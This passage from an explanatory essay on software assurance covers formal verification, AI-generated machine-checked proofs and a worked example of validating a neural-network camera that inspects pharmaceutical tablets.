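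Long arguments are also weaker than they look. If a claim depends on ten independent steps and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. This is a good reason to pay somebody outside the project to look for flaws in the argument, and to ask what result would have refuted each claim. A safety case is still worth writing, because a developer without one depends on the same steps without listing them.

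### Proof instead of a record

For ordinary software, *formal verification* can provide stronger evidence than a track record. People write a precise specification and prove mathematically that the program meets it for every possible input. Software called a proof assistant checks each step of the proof. The proof covers inputs that even a record of two million correct openings may not include, such as those nobody has thought of.

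*RAIN* (2026) names two landmarks, the operating system core seL4 and CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions. Around 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers on millions of random programs and found faults in every compiler, but those in CompCert were in parts that its proof of correctness did not cover. Such proofs used to be very expensive. The proof of seL4 covers fewer than 10,000 lines of code and took about 20 person-years, so old code was the only dependable code most companies could afford.

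AI is quickly changing how software is proved correct. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove that one step of another compiler preserves the meaning of programs. Human experts had needed several months for a similar step. Claude used their proof as a template and produced about 7,800 lines in about 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou guided it in plain language but wrote none of the proof. Claude also proved, with a counterexample, that part of the experts' technique does not work for the new step. The result covers only programs that eventually stop.

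Other agents have both written programs and proved them correct. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) describes one that wrote and verified an interpreter for 47 basic processor instructions within 30 minutes. The program passed 265 tests and ran for 12 hours on random inputs without crashing, although an AI also wrote the tests, so they may rest on the same mistaken assumptions as the program. The agent in *RAIN* proved over 90% of what it attempted in a collection published after its language model was released, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

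If proofs are easy to produce, the case for old code is weaker where people can say exactly what a program should do. For example, a new version of the program that looks up permits for the barrier may well deserve more trust with a proof than a ten-year-old version without one. The case for old code is stronger when nobody has written down the program's correct behaviour, because other programs may depend on its quirks, and a new version could meet its specification and still break those programs.

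A specially tailored program can also benefit from an existing program's track record. The agents in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) rewrite existing programs to run faster and prove that the new version behaves like the old one. Because the old program serves as the specification, its track record and its faults both carry over to the new version, which nobody has used yet.

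A proof covers only what somebody specified. A proof that Ariane 5's unit met its specification would not have saved the rocket, because the specification left out the new trajectory. Shaw considers it particularly hard to establish that a specification matches what people need, because so much of what they need is never written down. A neural network that recognises cracks has no precise specification to prove anything against. Proof is therefore most useful for the parts around the network, including the monitor and the backup in a simplex design.

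### A camera for one tablet line

A factory that makes one kind of white tablet wants to use a camera to find cracked ones. The tablets pass at 50,000 an hour. A neural network trained on photographs from this line classifies each tablet, and an air jet blows the defective ones off the belt. An old weighing machine further along removes tablets that are too light. No other factory has this system, but many of its components have long been in use.

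| Part | What past use supports | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, lamp and belt | How often they break down | Whether the pictures are sharp at this speed and with this coating |
| Operating system and arithmetic libraries | Most of what matters, for versions with a long record | Whether they deliver an answer in time |
| Design of the network | That such networks can learn to find defects | Whether this one has |
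| Trained weights | Nothing | Missed defects and wrongly rejected tablets, for each type of defect |
| Program that times the air jet | Nothing, because engineers wrote it for this line | Tests, or a proof that it fires at the tablet the camera rejected |
| Air jet and weighing machine | Their record in factories with similar tablets | Whether the jet hits the right tablet at this speed |

The factory first writes down the permitted conditions: this tablet, this coating, a range of belt speeds and a range of brightness. A light sensor and a few reference tablets at the start of each shift can check most of these conditions. If a check fails, the line stops or the inspectors take over. The model's weights stay frozen, as the draft European rules for drug factories would require.

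The trained weights take the most work to test. Showing a miss rate below 1% requires 300 cracked tablets. If one tablet in 10,000 is cracked, finding that many means checking about 3 million tablets, or 60 hours of production. That is manageable, but somebody has to find the cracked tablets without the camera's help, and inspectors miss some. Engineers can crack more tablets on purpose, but they should then check that the camera detects real cracks equally well.

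A random sample of 999 tablets has a 90% chance of containing no cracked ones, so a conformal prediction threshold based on it would guarantee almost nothing about cracks. The factory has to calibrate on defective tablets separately. For a 5% error target, 99 defective tablets are enough, with the 95th smallest score as the threshold. A 0.1% target would require at least 999.

Then the camera runs for a few weeks with the air jet disconnected, while the inspectors work as before. After this trial run, the factory connects the jet but keeps the inspectors checking the tablets that pass, and reduces the number of inspectors only if they find very little. The factory repeats the calibration and the trial run whenever it retrains the network or the supplier changes the coating.

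The weighing machine has a long record and does not use light, but it can still miss the same defective tablets as the camera. Suppose that of 1,000 defective tablets, 900 have a piece missing and 100 have a hairline crack. The camera misses one of the 900 and nine of the 100, or 1% overall. The weighing machine misses nine of the 900 and all 100 cracked tablets, which weigh the same as good ones, or about 11% overall. About nine of the 1,000 will get past both checks and reach a patient, nearly all of them with hairline cracks. Multiplying the two rates, as if the misses were independent, would give only about one. The factory would therefore do better to collect more tablets with hairline cracks for training and testing than to buy a second weighing machine.
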